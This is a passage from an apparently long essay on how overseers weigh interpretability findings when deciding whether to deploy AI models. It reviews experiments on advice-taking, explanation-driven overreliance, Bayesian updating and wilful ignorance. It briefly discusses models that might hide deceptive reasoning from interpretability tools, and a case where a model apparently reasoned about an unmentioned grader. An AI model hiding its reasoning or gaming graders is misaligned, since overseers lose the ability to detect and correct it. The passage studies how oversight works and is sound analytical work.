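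GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the students on a similar set of questions. Half of the students saw only its recommendation, and half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning. The table shows the average probability the students gave the correct answer after seeing the advice.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
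| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. The harm was greatest among students who had started with the correct answer. After wrong advice with an explanation, they put only 21.3% on that answer.

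Most of this deference occurred even without an explanation, though. Students who saw only a wrong recommendation put 14.3% of their points on the correct answer, less than the 20% an even split would have given it.

Khanna and colleagues explain the extra deference with a simple model. Suppose the AI is right with probability μ and, when it is wrong, is equally likely to recommend any of the four other options. A student who believes the explanation adds to the evidence then updates by the rule

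final odds = initial odds × μ / ((1 − μ)/4) × exp(λq)

The odds are the odds that the recommended medicine is correct. The middle term is the proper adjustment for the AI's accuracy, μ, and is about 10.8 when μ is 73%. The last term is the extra weight the student gives to a good explanation. In that term, q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student.

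For example, a student who gives the recommended medicine a 30% chance of being right should raise this to 82% after the recommendation. If a good explanation then leads the student to double the odds, the estimate rises to 90%. This second increase is a mistake because, in the model, GPT-4o writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong recommendations, so a good explanation is not evidence that the advice is correct.

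Khanna and colleagues estimated how much the students overrated the AI by calculating the accuracy that would have justified the size of each revision. With explanations, students updated as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Its true accuracy was about 73%.

The first of these figures is about 15 points too high, but explanations account for only about four of those points. Students who saw no explanation updated as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy only as above 70%, so a student who guessed about 80% wasn't being unreasonable.

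The students could to some extent tell good advice from bad, since they gave the AI more credit when it was right, by about 8 points without explanations and 9 points with them. Khanna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations made students less discerning, because explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because students presumably disagreed with the AI more often when it was wrong, which left them more room to revise.

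Showing students the AI's uncertainty didn't solve the problem. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by a statistically insignificant 3.1 points among those who saw a single recommendation. The students who saw probabilities still did better on those cases, with 11.6% on the correct answer against 7.3%, but the explanation removed much of their advantage.

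An exploratory analysis suggests that explanations are most dangerous for people who know the subject but are open to changing their minds. Among students whose first answers were better than average but who were less confident than average, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 12.4 points when the recommendation was wrong. When the recommendation was right, it raised accuracy by only 3.6 points, which was not a statistically significant gain. A bad interpretability finding could easily mislead an overseer with good judgment and an open mind, even though such a person might seem the ideal audience for this kind of evidence.

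Other experiments had mixed results. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations reduced the accuracy of 111 novice medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the diagnosis of skin conditions and found that explanations from a language model increased automation bias among lay people but not among experienced primary care physicians, who benefited from the AI's help whether or not it was correct.

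An overseer may also get more clues to a finding's reliability than these students did. Khanna and colleagues point out that people hesitate and hedge when they explain something to each other, which helps the listener judge how far to trust them. Researchers who brief an executive in person will do some of this, but if they instead send a polished summary drafted by a language model, the hedging may disappear.

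### Written reasons and rejected proposals

The medical students answered exam questions with one correct answer. Whether a model is safe enough to release is harder to settle. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), a study led by researchers at Harvard Business School and the University of Washington, examined a decision closer to that one. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues asked 228 people to screen 48 real entries in a competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. The entries proposed ways to improve access to health care, and the screeners decided which should go on to the next round.

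Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had GPT-4's help, with or without a rationale, than when they worked alone.

Seeing a rationale made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 when it recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds. It made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective grounds. Experts and non-experts responded alike, although the "experts" were people connected with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers. Explanations might therefore have little influence on an overseer's judgment of whether a model passed a fixed test, but more on their judgment of whether its remaining risks are acceptable.

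Following GPT-4 more often did not lead to better decisions. A later version of the study compared the screeners' decisions with an independent expert panel's. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its conclusion that recommendations improved decisions when given without explanations, but not when given with them. Explanations made screeners especially willing to follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives", meaning rejected proposals that the panel would have let through.

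The researchers attribute this to people no longer checking for themselves once they had a persuasive text to read. The 2025 version contains slight evidence of the opposite. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen a rationale. They may have checked the rationale and found it inadequate, or they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

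An overseer who behaved like these screeners would be too ready to stop a model after a persuasive false alarm. But the screeners lost nothing by rejecting a good proposal, whereas an AI company that holds back a safe model loses revenue. The bias toward rejection may therefore be much weaker, or even reversed, when a company decides whether to release a model.

Lane and colleagues stress that GPT-4's rationales were only plausible text to accompany its verdicts. Interpretability research is supposed to provide faithful explanations, which describe the process that actually produced the model's output. But an executive who can't check the research may not be able to tell the two kinds of explanation apart, and may judge both by how convincing they sound.

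### If the evidence is always correct

People cannot rely too much on a tool that never makes a mistake. Commission errors like those in the mammography experiment would disappear, and so would omission errors, at least on the question the tool had answered.

In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, explanations would improve accuracy overall whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. If the AI were always right, they would add the full 6.3 points.

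The overreliance experiments are still relevant when the evidence is perfect, in two ways. First, they show that people don't always discount advice. Medical students who had chosen the wrong medicine put an average of 74.6% on the right one after seeing a recommendation alone, and 88.4% after seeing a recommendation with an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always stay close to their first opinion. An overseer might also accept a correct finding, particularly on a technical question where they had no strong view.

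Second, they give overseers a reason to be careful with findings they can't verify. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and would deploy it only if the chance were below 10%. A tool then classifies the model as safe. If the tool is right 73% of the time for both safe and dangerous models, the chance of danger falls to about 14%, and the overseer should not deploy it. But if a persuasive explanation leads the overseer to treat the tool as 88.2% accurate, they will put the chance at about 5% and deploy. An overseer who knows that explanations have this effect might reasonably give them less weight, and would then also discount a perfect tool.

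Even a correct explanation can mislead people when it accompanies a wrong conclusion. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who read chest X-rays with help from an AI. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, correct explanations misled participants into agreeing with it. Because real interpretability evidence is imperfect, a correct finding that a model internally represents a hazard could similarly make overseers more likely to believe a false claim that it will act safely.

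### Why the same overseer can make both errors

People who worry about discounting can reply that the overreliance experiments mostly study what happens when the machine is wrong. As AI systems become more accurate, it matters more how people respond when they disagree with a machine that is right. In-Mind argues that rejecting correct advice is now the bigger problem. In studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching and fake reviews, people with an accurate AI often did better than they would have alone but worse than the AI alone, so they must have overruled it in some cases where it was right. One suggested reason is that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving every recommendation doesn't feel like a contribution.

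The same habit can produce both results. Suppose an overseer accepts 70% of the findings that contradict their own view, without being able to tell which are correct. They will wrongly reject 30% of the correct findings and wrongly accept 70% of the incorrect ones. An experimenter who tested only incorrect findings would conclude that the overseer trusted the tool far too much, while one who tested only correct findings would see the overseer ignore nearly a third of them. If the overseer trusted the tool more in general, they would reject fewer correct findings but accept more incorrect ones.

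A level of trust that is too high for an imperfect tool can still be too low for a perfect one. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous and, like the medical students with explanations, treats a 73%-accurate tool as if it were 88.2% accurate. After an alarm, the overseer raises this estimate to 28%, which is overreliance because the tool's real accuracy justifies only about 12%. But if the tool were perfect and the overseer didn't know it, the correct estimate would be 100%. An overseer who deploys models whenever the estimate is below 50% would then deploy a dangerous one.

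People can also trust one source so much that they ignore another. Michigan Engineering, at the University of Michigan, describes an experiment in which clinicians became less accurate when they used AI models that researchers had deliberately biased. Explanations correctly showed that the models were relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a good reason to distrust the models' answers, but it did not help the clinicians recover their lost accuracy.

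This resembles the failure that an interpretability team would fear most. An executive might read a fluent summary of a model's good test results, perhaps written by the model itself, and find it so convincing that a correct finding about the model's internals makes little difference. Trusting the summary too much would cause the executive to trust the finding too little. Radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had the opposite problem, automation neglect, because they held on to their own information.

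## The view that discounting is reasonable when reliability is unknown

An overseer usually can't know whether an interpretability finding is correct. A careful person gives an unproven source less than full weight, and this is the right policy even when the source happens to be right. Some of what psychologists call discounting may therefore be good judgment, even though an overseer who only half believes a correct finding looks stubborn to anyone who knows it is correct.

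### What Bayes' rule recommends

Suppose an overseer sees a 5% chance that a model is dangerous. They believe that the interpretability tool raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and also, by mistake, for 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the tool would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms would be correct, so by Bayes' rule the overseer's estimate after an alarm should be

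(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

This is the right estimate given what the overseer believes, even if this alarm is correct and the tool never makes a mistake. It amounts to giving the alarm a weight of 0.29. The overseer who gave it the average weight of 0.39 ended up higher, at 42%, and overreacted if they believed these error rates. A low weight alone therefore doesn't prove bias, because the right weight depends on what the person had reason to believe about the source.

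The correct weight also depends on the finding. If an overseer's initial estimate is 30% and the same tool gives an all-clear, the estimate should fall to about 5%, which is a weight of 0.85. The table shows the correct estimates for tools with different error rates.

| Dangerous models the tool flags | Safe models the tool flags | After an alarm, starting at 5% | After an all-clear, starting at 30% |
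|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 34% | 0% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% | 21% | 19% |

When danger seems unlikely, an alarm's value as evidence depends mostly on how rarely the tool flags safe models. This false alarm rate is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, a team would have to run the tool on about 300 safe models without a false alarm. No company has 300 frontier models that it knows to be safe, so the team would have to test the tool on small research models and hope that the results also hold for frontier models.

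The overseer may not know the tool's error rates. Suppose they think the tool is equally likely to be perfect or worthless, and that a worthless tool would flag half of all models at random. After an alarm, their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous should rise from 5% to just 14%. Because they thought danger was unlikely, they should mostly attribute the alarm to a worthless tool, and their confidence that the tool is perfect should drop from 50% to 9%. Even an overseer who began 90% sure that the tool was perfect should end up thinking the model is only 50% likely to be dangerous. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this reasoning from that of an executive who dismisses a tool because they dislike its result.

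### Wariness as a default

Most people don't calculate like this, but they may have habits with a similar effect. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Like Trouche and colleagues, they trace this wariness mainly to conflicts of interest and less to doubts about competence, since other people are wrong no more often than we are. On their account, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and allows people to trust each other most of the time, much as people can walk through crowds without fear partly because everyone watches where others are going.

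Researchers who have spent a year on an interpretability tool have a reason to present its findings as important, even though they and their chief executive presumably share many goals. The executive might therefore give the findings less weight.

Vigilance may also improve the advice. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are reliable largely because their listeners are on guard. If this holds inside companies, an overseer who questions every finding may get better findings in future. Applying Bayes' rule to a single decision leaves out this benefit.

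But would wariness lead people to discount advice as heavily as they do in experiments? In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery tried to find out by simulating evolution. Each simulated population had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 60 decisions by combining its own estimate with another agent's advice. Agents that made better decisions had more offspring, which inherited their parent's weighting, with occasional mutations. Advisers were on average as good as the agents they advised, so without any complications the best policy was to weight both estimates equally. Jaquiery then added one complication at a time and ran each version for 100 generations:

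- **Misleading advice.** Advisers occasionally gave an extreme answer in the wrong direction. If this happened in just 0.6–0.9% of cases, agents evolved to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimates.
- **Careless advice.** Advisers gave noisier estimates than they would have made for themselves. About 30% more noise produced the same self-weights.
- **Misunderstood advice.** Some agents exaggerated their confidence and others did not, so they misread each other. Discounting evolved here too, although every adviser was competent and honest.

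A self-weight of 70–80% corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.2–0.3, close to the 0.27 that Yaniv's students gave to advice. In the first scenario, most agents never received a misleading answer, so discounting advice can benefit even people whose advisers have always been honest.

The match with real data is less impressive than it seems, because Jaquiery could adjust how bad the advice was until the results fitted. The misleading answers were also absurdly wrong, which the agents had no way to notice. People do notice, so misleading advice would have to be subtler and more common to have the same effect on them. The agents also couldn't learn which advisers were good. The simulations show only that discounting could have evolved for sensible reasons.

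### Do people adjust to the risks?

If people discount advice as a defence, they should discount it more when the danger is greater. Jaquiery tested this in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* by asking participants to date historical events with help from two advisers. Participants were told that one adviser would give the best advice it could, while the other might sometimes try to steer them away from the correct answer. The same procedure actually generated both advisers' answers.

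Participants gave the supposedly honest adviser an average weight of 0.67 and the suspect one 0.48. This comparison includes only advice that participants had rated as honest, so they gave the suspect adviser less weight even when they believed it. The final sample had only 17 people, though the experiment replicated an earlier study with the same result. In a follow-up with 46 people and groups of advisers, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44, and the evidence fell just short of the standard Jaquiery had set. In both experiments, participants were also more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far from their own estimate. An overseer who expects a model to be safe might likewise question the team's motives only after the team raises an alarm.

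Jaquiery had less success showing that people discount advice because they might misunderstand it. In one experiment, 33 people got to know a cautious adviser and a confident one. Moderately confident answers were usually right when they came from the cautious adviser and usually wrong when they came from the confident one. Participants saw scorecards that showed this, yet they gave these answers about the same weight whichever adviser they came from. People seem to respond to how confident advice sounds without correcting for who is speaking, although Jaquiery suspects that the experiment may have been too artificial to show such a correction. If so, overseers could side with a product team that always sounds certain over a careful interpretability team that calls a finding "somewhat concerning".

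Jaquiery concedes that a rational account of discounting has trouble explaining why people give several advisers no more total weight than one. In a 2011 online discussion of Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier suggested that this habit might protect people from advisers who all got their opinion from the same source. Yaniv replied that people are too impressed when advisers agree, even if the advisers share a source, and not impressed enough by independent opinions that conflict.

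Yaniv also proposed a way to test whether people discount advice because they distrust the adviser. If they do, they should stop when the adviser is paid according to how well the recipient does. Mercier doubted that this would settle the matter, since people's interests may have aligned perfectly so rarely during human evolution that recipients would stay wary anyway. That may be true, but it makes the evolutionary explanation hard to disprove.

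### When nobody knows how good the source is

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people respond to a source of unknown reliability. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means the process by which an AI arrives at its recommendations. The researchers showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgment that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the AI's judgment.

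The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants leaned the right way 62% of the time before its advice and 66% after it, and about nine in ten would have done better to copy the AI. In 79% of cases they didn't change their answer at all. Averaged over all cases, including those with no change, the size of the shift depended on what they had believed:

- People who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 moved by less than one percentage point, on average, when the AI agreed.
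- People who put the probability at 10% or less, with an average of 2.5%, moved to an average of 32% when the AI said "over 21".
- People who were slightly below 50% moved up by only about 8 points after the same recommendation.

The AI said "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't. By Bayes' rule, if its errors were unrelated to the participants' own, hearing "over 21" should have moved a participant who saw a 2.5% chance that someone was over 21 to only about 7%, and one who saw a 45% chance up by 24 points. So the participants overreacted when the AI contradicted a confident belief and underreacted when they were unsure.

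A simple rule describes the average pattern well. People who already lean the same way as the AI keep their estimate, and everyone else moves about 56% of the way towards 50%. This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the averages, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule like the one Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists. However, the Bayesian version fitted roughly a third of individuals better. After an alarm, an overseer who followed the simple rule would raise their estimated probability of danger from 5% to 30%. An alarm would never move them above 50%, however good the tool was, because a belief of 50% is already consistent with the claim that the model is "more likely" dangerous. If they would block a release only at a probability of 50% or more, no such alarm could stop it.

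Kovach and colleagues explain why it is unclear how much these participants should have changed their beliefs, and so whether they were irrational. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the AI would make this recommendation about this face, given what the participant has already seen in it. Nobody told the participants this probability, and they couldn't work it out from the AI's overall accuracy. The AI's agreement means little if it tends to fail on the same faces that fool people, but a lot if it fails on other faces. Almost any change in belief is therefore correct under some assumption about where the AI fails. The exception is a person who is completely certain, who should not change their belief at all. Many participants who reported certainty or near-certainty changed their beliefs a lot, though those who set the slider to 0% may have only meant "very unlikely".

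Overseers have the same difficulty. Suppose a model has passed every behavioural test, so the overseer puts the probability that it is dangerous at 5%. The tool flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones overall, but the overseer needs to know its rates for models that pass the tests. If it still flags 90% of the dangerous models in that group but only 2% of the safe ones, an alarm should raise the estimate to 70%. If it flags 30% of the safe ones, the estimate should rise to just 14%. Two overseers who assume these different rates could cite the same overall accuracy figures and reach different estimates without either making a mistake.

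### How far to trust present tools

Overseers also have more specific reasons to doubt interpretability evidence. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argued that current research is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether a very capable AI is safe. Nanda is a prominent interpretability researcher who once believed the opposite. The tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against, and a clever enough model might learn to hide its reasoning. Showing that a model is *not* deceptive is especially hard, because the deception could be in a part of the model that nobody understands. Nanda is more hopeful about detecting a misaligned model than about confirming that a model is safe.

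This affects all-clears most. If a tool catches only half of dangerous models, as in the last row of the table, even a correct all-clear leaves the overseer with a 19% estimate that the model is dangerous, which is above the 10% threshold for deployment.

Nanda recommends interpretability tools as one layer of defence among several. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, as a boring technique that works.

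Research from 2026 gives further grounds for caution about a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, one that describes a snapshot of a model's internal activity in English and another that tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. Researchers train the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors commonly use these tools before deployment. For example, while training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers used them to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. An overseer could easily receive a finding like this in fluent English.

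Many of the descriptions contain invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four such tools that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the tool, 76–93% of the claims either had no support in the text the model had been reading or contradicted it. The researchers also trained tools of their own. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one of these produced the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Invented details in these tools' descriptions increased as the reconstructions improved.

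Yet the descriptions were informative enough that a language model shown only a description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten options at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support could also be true of the internal activity of the model being studied, which the tool is meant to describe.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the test, because a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the snapshot, not that the description is true. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. Experiments support this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions picked out the right snapshot from 40 candidates 95% of the time,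 and did equally well after the researchers made one of the claims false. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), researchers reversed claims one by one to see whether the reconstruction depended on them. For one released tool, they could detect this dependence for only about 2% of the claims.

Some of this is fixable. Bazzani and Mossing made the checkable claims considerably more accurate by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training, but the descriptions became vague when they did this throughout training. According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and confirms them with other methods before fully trusting them. The most convincing method is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For example, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing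 Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". Each prompt takes a lot of work to check this way, so overseers will often see findings that nobody has tested like this.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. An executive can hardly be expected to know how reliable a tool is if specialists can't agree on it.

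### Whether the weight follows the quality

These doubts justify giving today's tools less than full weight, but they don't justify every discount. A careful overseer should give a tool more weight as it becomes more reliable. If the tool's false alarm rate on safe models fell from 10% to 1%, the overseer at 5% should raise the weight on an alarm from 0.29 to 0.82. An overseer who would give it 0.39 in both cases is not responding to the tool's reliability.

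People give better advice more weight, but not enough. Jaquiery describes an experiment by Soll and Mannes in which participants estimated basketball teams' scoring averages with help from advisers who were better, equal or worse at the task. Participants gave better advisers more weight, but even those with better advisers relied more on their own estimates than on the advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger found a similar pattern even when people got feedback.

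The face experiment fits less well with the view that discounting is reasonable. Half of the participants were told how accurate the AI was and saw a reminder of its success rates with every recommendation. If people discount advice because they don't know how reliable its source is, this group should have behaved differently. But both groups revised their beliefs in much the same way and ended up about equally accurate. This may be partly because participants didn't absorb the information. Those who had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time later put its accuracy at 68% on average, almost the same as the 67% guessed by those who had been told nothing.

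Participants who thought the AI was more accurate did give it more weight, and those who were more confident in their own first answers gave it less. This fits other evidence that perceived quality predicts weight better than actual quality does. Participants may have been reasonable to act on their beliefs about the AI, but those beliefs barely responded to its record. Publishing an interpretability tool's error rates might therefore do little to increase overseers' trust in it, even if the tool deserved far more. The face experiment can't establish this, because its participants spent a few seconds on each photograph, whereas an overseer could spend days questioning the interpretability team about a single finding.

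## The view that incentives decide whether evidence is used

An overseer could question the interpretability team for days, believe everything they report, and still release the model. The last of the four views attributes this to incentives. A company that holds back a model loses revenue and may fall behind its competitors, and the executives who make the decision feel those losses at once. They may also prefer not to learn anything that would oblige them to hold the model back.

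### Where a finding can get lost

An overseer might not look at a finding, might look but not believe it, or might believe it and deploy anyway. Suppose an overseer believes there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and the interpretability team has a correct warning to report.

| What the overseer does | Estimate afterwards | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 5% | Undefined, since the overseer never received the advice |
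| Looks but doesn't fully believe it | Below 100% | Below 1 |
| Believes it and deploys anyway | 100% | 1 |

The weight of advice measures only whether people believe the advice. Judge–advisor experiments show everyone the advice, so nobody can avoid it, and an overseer who believes the alarm but deploys anyway gets a perfect score. Researchers also can't tell from a low weight alone why someone discounted the advice. Someone who stands to lose a bonus may find faults in a report that they would otherwise have accepted, and this produces the same low weight as egocentric discounting.

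Incentives can also change the decision without changing what anyone believes. The deployment threshold, B/(B + L), is 10% if the harm from a dangerous release is nine times the benefit of a safe one. Suppose the overseer personally receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a hundredth of the harm. Their own threshold is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 53%. An overseer whose estimate of the probability of danger rose to 42% after an alarm should stop the model, but would do better personally by releasing it.

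This argument works only while the overseer has some doubt that the model is dangerous. If they are certain, releasing it brings them no benefit in this calculation, and even a small share of the harm should stop them. Incentives can lead an overseer to ignore perfect evidence they fully believe only if they expect to gain from releasing a dangerous model. That could happen if the revenue arrives this year while the harm comes later and falls on other people, or if a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous.

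### The origin of research on wilful ignorance

Psychologists and economists call it wilful ignorance when people avoid information about how their actions affect others, as an excuse to be selfish. Much of the research builds on an experiment by Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants chose between two options, which paid them and an anonymous second person as follows:

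| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other |
| B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other |

The chooser always earned more from A. They didn't know which column applied, but they could find out for free before choosing. Many didn't, and people who could avoid the information chose A considerably more often than people who had to see it. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions from 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and the chance to avoid it made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less common.

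Free information should never hurt a decision-maker who can ignore it, so avoiding it on purpose makes sense only if knowing it harms them. Suppose an overseer would gain 10 from releasing a model, but would lose 6 through guilt or legal trouble only if they knew it was dangerous. They would release it either way, since 10 is more than 6. Looking at the evidence lowers their expected gain by 0.3 if the chance of danger is 5%, and by 1.8 if it is 30%. The overseer therefore has the most reason not to look when they suspect that the news is bad. A tool that everyone knew to be perfect could strengthen that reason, because after an alarm the overseer could no longer claim to have had doubts.

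However, many people who don't look have no selfish reason to avoid the information. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2023) repeated the experiment and added a version in which both payments went to other people. Participants in that version couldn't gain from choosing A, so they didn't need an excuse, but many still didn't look. Across six studies with 6,421 people, Exley and Kessler estimated that the wish to protect one's image explained less than half as much avoidance as the usual comparison suggested. The rest may have come from laziness, inattention, confusion or a dislike of bad news. Similarly, an executive may leave an interpretability report unread because they are busy, rather than because they want an excuse to deploy the model.

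### Loan officers who avoided the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested whether people would avoid an AI's explanation for selfish reasons. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their answers could decide what happened to real applicants. Each participant considered two unemployed people who wanted interest-free $10,000 loans. An AI had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. The participant could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two alike.

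Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 online participants, split evenly between two payment schemes. According to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, one group received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the other received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Most participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's assessment, and some could also choose whether to see the assessment itself. Some read beforehand that the explanation might concern financial factors, and others that it might concern race and gender.

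In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants who had a choice asked for the AI's prediction, but only about 45% asked for the explanation. The bonus for repayment made participants more likely to seek the prediction, which could help them earn the money, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The increase in avoidance was about 10 percentage points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

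Two variations suggest that participants were specifically avoiding evidence of discrimination. The effect weakened when Chan described the explanations as purely financial, and it nearly disappeared when the borrowers' profiles replaced race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even. If the bonus had only made people impatient with extra reading, they should have skipped these explanations just as often.

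Participants who did learn that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies that the share rose from about 18% to about 26%. The explanation changed some decisions without changing how accurate participants thought the AI was. But most participants who saw evidence of discrimination still followed the AI. Some may have believed the evidence but wanted the money, while others may have thought it right to lend to whoever was most likely to repay.

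Choosing not to find out whether the AI had used race and gender did little to protect people from blame. In a later part of the experiment, participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation for profit. They took away 13.3% of that person's earnings on average, and penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out.

A deployment decision involves the same basic conflict, since an interpretability finding may show that a profitable release would harm other people. But the explanations in the experiment showed how much each of a borrower's characteristics contributed to the AI's prediction, not how the model worked internally. They also didn't imply that the prediction was wrong, whereas a warning about a dangerous model means that the plan to release it is a mistake.

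It is also unclear whether the effect would be larger in a company. A one-dollar bonus is trivial next to what a large AI company earns from a release, but executives are not anonymous, and their colleagues would know that the finding existed. Developers also publish some of their interpretability findings, which makes them harder to overlook. Executives who wanted to avoid a finding would probably do so earlier, by not commissioning the analysis, giving it a narrow scope or scheduling it for after the release. More than half of Chan's participants skipped the explanation, and the bonus accounted for a gap of only about 9 points, so most of the avoidance must have had some other cause.

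Incentives can also improve the use of evidence. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) paid people either $0.01 or $0.50 for each maze they solved correctly with an AI's help. The larger bonus made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. However, a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The maze bonus also differed from Chan's, which rewarded one outcome, repayment, and is closer to what a company does when it pays its executives for successful launches.

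### Undervaluing an explanation by mistake

Some people turn down explanations for reasons other than protecting a bonus. Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict and found that people also misjudge what an explanation is worth. The registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), called for 1,000 participants to predict whether a past applicant had repaid a loan, with a possible bonus for being right. An AI had labelled the applicant "high risk". Participants said how much they would pay for one line naming the main reason for the label, under rules that made it in their interest to answer truthfully.

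The applicant had been out of work for two years. After participants had named their price, they received a free note explaining that the applicant had spent that time in an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant a dismissal, so the label was probably unfounded if the gap was the main reason for it. The note was irrelevant if the label had a different main reason.

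Participants then named a price again, and it fell by 25.6%. It should have risen, because they could now use the explanation to decide whether to trust the AI.

For example, suppose the gap is the main reason for half of all such labels. Before the note, the applicant has a 30% chance of repaying whatever the reason, so the participant should predict default and will be right 70% of the time with or without the explanation. After the note, suppose the chance of repaying is 80% if the gap was the reason and still 30% if it wasn't. Without the explanation, the participant faces an average chance of 55%, predicts repayment, and is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, they predict repayment only when the gap was the reason, and are right 75% of the time. The note has therefore raised the explanation's contribution to accuracy from zero to 20 percentage points.

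To see this, participants had to imagine each possible explanation and work out what they would do after reading it. Economists call the inability to do this unaided a failure of contingent reasoning. Niederle and Vespa (2023) give an example in *Cognitive Limitations*. A jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and someone draws a ball without showing it. You and two computers vote on its colour, and you win a prize if the majority is right. One computer always votes red, and the other knows the colour and votes truthfully.

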